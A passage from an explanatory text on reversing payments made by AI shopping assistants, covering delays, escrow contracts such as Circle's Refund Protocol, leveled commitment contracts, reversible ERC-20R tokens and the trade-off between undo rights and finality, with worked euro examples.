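Suppose the assistant holds the desk order for three hours and the user notices a third of errors in that time. The delay is worth 0.1 × 122 × 1/3, or about 4 euros. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a 20-euro discount ends in the meantime, the delay has an expected cost of 1 euro, so it is worthwhile. It takes less of the user's attention than a question does, because the user needs to respond only if something is wrong. But this means the assistant treats silence as approval, so the delay doesn't help if the user is asleep or ignores the notice.

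*ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (Wang, Wang and Boneh, 2022) describes two cryptocurrency designs that use delays to protect against theft. In Reversecoin, a payment waits before it becomes final, and the owner can use a key kept offline to cancel it or confirm it at once. A similar proposal for bitcoin gives the owner of a protected account 24 hours to reverse a withdrawal. Both fail if a thief steals the confirming key or tricks the owner into using it.

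### Escrow

In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until an agreed condition is met or a deadline passes. The seller knows the money exists, and the buyer doesn't have to get it back from the seller if the deal falls through.

Circle's *Refund Protocol* (2025) applies this to stablecoins. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, published it as a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and holds or moves money according to fixed rules.

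1. The buyer pays the contract and names the seller, the amount and an address for any refund.
2. The contract holds the money for a set period. The seller can refund it at any time during that period.
3. If the seller refuses, the buyer can appeal to an arbiter, who can send the money back to the refund address but not to an address of the arbiter's own choosing.
4. If nobody has refunded the payment by the end of the period, the seller can withdraw it without the arbiter's permission.

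These limits keep the arbiter from taking the money directly. But a dishonest arbiter can buy hiking boots from the seller under another name, receive them, and approve a refund to itself. The arbiter may also let the seller withdraw early for a fee the seller agrees to. If a buyer later wins a refund and the seller's balance is empty, the arbiter can pay the refund and record a debt for the seller to repay from future sales.

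The main drawback of escrow is that money sits idle. At 5 per cent annual interest, holding 400 euros for 14 days costs the seller about 77 cents. That is small for one desk, but a shop with sales of a million euros a month would have about 467,000 euros tied up at any time, and it may need that money to buy stock.

Somebody also has to judge whether the seller has fulfilled the agreement. In a sample application, Circle's blockchain Arc uses the Refund Protocol with an AI model that compares a freelancer's work with the agreed criteria and then triggers payment or a refund. This makes the decision fast, but its accuracy then depends on how well the model assesses the work.

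*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) replaces part of that judgement with mathematical proof. In its example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three hotel nights and obtain a visa, and places the agency's 300-euro fee in escrow. Before every action, the agency's agent must supply a proof that the action respects the contract's terms, such as a budget of 2,000 euros, and a program checks the proof. When the agent proves that the bookings and the visa are in place, the program releases the fee without asking the family. If the authorities refuse the visa, or 30 days pass, the program refunds the fee.

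Neither side can hold up the other at the end, because both agreed in advance what would happen. But the escrow covers only the fee. If the authorities refuse the visa after the agent has booked three hotel nights, the family automatically gets 300 euros back but must still cancel each hotel booking under that hotel's terms. The program can enforce only what the parties wrote, but the family could have required refundable bookings in the contract.

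### Leveled commitment contracts

*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) is about contracts that either side may leave by paying a penalty fixed in advance. The person leaving doesn't need to give a reason, so the other side has nothing to verify. When a contract depends on future events, such as one that lets a buyer cancel only if a flat rental falls through, the seller has to check whether the event really happened.

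One of their numerical examples can be retold with a user who wants a carpenter to build a shelf. Before the work starts, the user may find a cheaper offer, equally likely to be any price from 0 to 100 euros. The carpenter has time for only one job and may be offered another, equally likely to pay anything from 0 to 110 euros. Without a contract, the user expects to pay 50 euros and the carpenter expects to earn 55. No binding contract can suit both, because the user would pay at most 50 and the carpenter would want at least 55.

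Suppose they instead agree on a price of 52.50 euros and let the user leave for 30 euros and the carpenter for 20. Each learns their own outside offer but not the other's, and the carpenter decides first.

The user leaves if the cheaper offer is below 22.50, because 22.50 plus the penalty of 30 equals the price. The chance of this is 0.225. A carpenter with another offer of b euros gets b − 20 by leaving. By staying, the carpenter can expect

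0.225 × (b + 30) + 0.775 × 52.50

The two amounts are equal when b is about 87, so the carpenter leaves only for a job that pays more than that.

| Outcome | Chance | User pays on average | Carpenter gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter leaves | 21% | 30.00 | 78.50 |
| Carpenter stays, user leaves | 18% | 41.25 | 73.50 |
| Both stay | 61% | 52.50 | 52.50 |
| All outcomes | 100% | 45.80 | 61.70 |

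Compared with having no contract, the user saves about 4 euros on average and the carpenter gains nearly 7, because each can take an unusually good offer and still compensate the other.

The carpenter's decision also shows how such contracts can go wrong. A carpenter who ignored the user's choice would leave for any job paying more than 72.50. With an offer of 80, leaving would bring 60 euros, more than the contract price, but the carpenter stays, hoping that the user will leave first and pay the 30. Both sides may therefore remain in a contract that each would be better off leaving. Sandholm and Zhou (1999), in *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts*, found that different procedures for leaving produce the same total expected gain once the parties have chosen the best price and penalties for each procedure. This no longer holds if one party is especially averse to risk, as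 a user who might miss the rent would be.

For the desk, an exit penalty of 100 euros would cover what the shop loses on a return. The user would then return the desk only if returning it was worth more than 100 euros to them. Penalties can also rise with time, perhaps from 5 euros before packing to 40 once the desk is on the lorry and 100 after delivery. The assistant would no longer have to predict whether the shop will agree to a return, since it would already have agreed to a price. The assistant would still have to estimate whether the shop will pay what it owes.

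However, the shop may have the right to leave too. If it can cancel for 20 euros, a user who has already given away their old desk may end up without one. Groza (2013), in *Designing Electronic Markets for Defeasible-based Contractual Agents*, compares penalties set in advance with several legal measures of damages. Suppose the desk is worth 500 euros to the user, the price is 400, and the next cheapest shop charged 420 when the user ordered. If the first shop cancels before the user has paid, it would owe 100 euros in damages to leave the user as well off as if it had delivered the desk, or 80 to leave them as well off as if they had bought from the other shop. A fixed penalty of 20 is quicker and more certain than either measure, but it leaves most of the loss with the user.

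### Reversible tokens

Wang, Wang and Boneh proposed ERC-20R, a version of Ethereum's most widely used token standard, ERC-20. It allows a payment to be reversed for a short period after it goes through, such as four days. They focus mainly on theft, but also mention a blockchain project that lost about $36 million in May 2022 by sending it to a mistyped address.

Under the proposal, the victim of a theft asks for a freeze, supplies evidence and stakes some money. A group of perhaps 12 judges, drawn at random from a pool, decides within a day or two whether to freeze the tokens. A full hearing follows and may take weeks or months. If the victim wins, the contract returns the tokens without the holder's consent.

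The freeze has to follow stolen tokens into other accounts. If a thief takes 400 tokens, sends 100 to each of two other accounts and keeps 200, the program freezes 200 in the thief's account and 100 in each of the others, even if the owners of those accounts are honest. A separate standard for unique digital items works similarly, so someone who innocently buys a stolen item may lose it to the original owner. This is harsher on the buyer than the English rule, which lets an innocent buyer keep goods bought from a fraudster before the deceived seller rescinds the original sale.

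This proposal replaces the recipient's consent with the judges' decision, so an agent would have to estimate how the judges would rule. It would not help a user who regrets a purchase, because a freeze request needs evidence of an unauthorised transfer. The judges may also take bribes or decide carelessly. The proposal would keep their identities secret until they have voted, which makes bribery harder but not impossible.

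The 2022 work was a proposal with a prototype. *R-Pool and Settlement Markets for Recoverable ERC-20R Tokens* (2023) followed it with work on markets for tokens that can still be reversed. Kaili Wang, who co-wrote the 2022 work, later helped lead Circle's escrow project, which holds the money back instead of retrieving it after payment.

In September 2025, ForkLog's *Circle Explores Reversible Transactions for USDC* (2025) reported that Circle was looking at ways to reverse payments. According to Unlock Blockchain, Circle's president, Heath Tarbert, suggested that some reversal for fraud might be possible "provided all the parties agree". Arc would add a payment in the other direction, much like a card refund, rather than erase the original. One of Circle's services has supported Arc's main network since 16 September 2026, according to Circle's *Release notes* (2026). These payments still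 depend on consent, so they make a refund easier to carry out but don't make an unwilling recipient more likely to agree to one.

### Abuse of undo rights

Making a payment easier to undo also makes it easier to cheat the person who received it. Wang and colleagues point to an earlier token that let the sender recall a payment within 30 days. A customer could pay for a service, wait until the work was finished, and take the money back on day 28.

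Requiring evidence and a stake makes false claims less attractive. Suppose a false claim for 400 euros succeeds one time in ten, and the claimant otherwise loses the stake. A stake of 45 euros is just enough to make such claims unprofitable, because 0.1 × 400 is less than 0.9 × 45. An honest claimant with an 80 per cent chance of winning can still expect to gain about 311 euros. But a stake only works well alongside good judges. If they are so careless that half of all false claims succeed, the stake would have to exceed 400 euros, which many honest victims could not afford.

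Undo rights also tempt agents into behaviour that falls short of fraud. Sandholm and Lesser note that an agent can make offers to several parties at once and later withdraw from all but one. With suitable penalties, this speeds up bargaining and compensates the other parties. But if an assistant orders three desks under a free return policy, intending to keep one, the shops pay for its search. An agent can fairly leave a contract by paying the agreed price for leaving, but it should count the other side's costs when that price doesn't cover them.

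### Who pays for the right

Sellers recover the cost of returns through their prices. In the earlier example, a shop that loses 100 euros on each return and takes back one desk in five must add about 20 euros to the price of each desk. An assistant that makes one wrong order in ten costs the shop an average of 10 euros per sale, and one that asks its user first costs about 1 euro. If the shop can't tell careful buyers from careless ones, careful buyers pay more than their own returns cost.

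If returns are an optional extra, careful buyers may stop paying for them. If the remaining customers return half of their desks, the shop must charge 50 euros per sale to cover the returns, which drives away more of the careful buyers. A shop could avoid this by charging assistants with a good record less for the right to return a desk, or by charging buyers when they return one instead of in advance.

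An and Lesser (2011) analyse a version of leveled commitment in which the two sides negotiate the penalty together with the contract price. A buyer who wants a low penalty for leaving can then expect to pay a higher price. Groza describes the same trade-off on the seller's side, where one contract has a high price and high damages if the seller fails to deliver, and another has a low price and low damages. Buyers can choose between them according to how much a failure would hurt them.

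When other people charge for an undo, the agent should therefore compare the charge with what the right to undo is worth in that case, rather than rule out arranging one. In the example above, the right was worth 32 euros before the agent asked the user and 3 euros afterwards.

### The value of finality

A person who receives money or goods has a legitimate interest in knowing they can keep them. A carpenter who can't be sure of keeping a 400-euro payment will hesitate to spend it on wood, and a neighbour who might have to return a desk next month can't sensibly furnish a room around it.

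Wang and colleagues show how this uncertainty spreads. Suppose Alice receives reversible tokens and wants to exchange them with Bob for ordinary ether, which he can't get back once he sends it. If Alice's tokens were stolen, Bob could lose them and have nothing, so he will wait four days before sending the ether or charge more for the risk. If both tokens are reversible, he can exchange them at once, because he could ask for his own payment back. Wang and colleagues expect this to push other tokens towards becoming reversible too. Circle's early withdrawal fee also puts a price on finality, since a seller who wants the money before the holding period ends pays the arbiter.

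The right length for an undo period depends on how quickly people notice errors. Suppose 1 per cent of 400-euro payments are wrong, every error noticed within the period can be reversed in full, and each day of uncertainty costs the recipient 1 euro. If senders notice half of all errors on the first day, a one-day undo period saves an average of 2 euros per payment. If they notice another quarter on the second day, adding that day saves 1 euro, the same as it costs. If they notice another eighth on the third day, adding that day saves only 50 cents, which is less than it costs.

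A single fixed period would therefore suit few payments. With the same error rate and daily cost, a 4,000-euro payment would justify a period of about five days. A payment for food the recipient has already cooked and served would justify almost none, unless the sender had typed the wrong amount.
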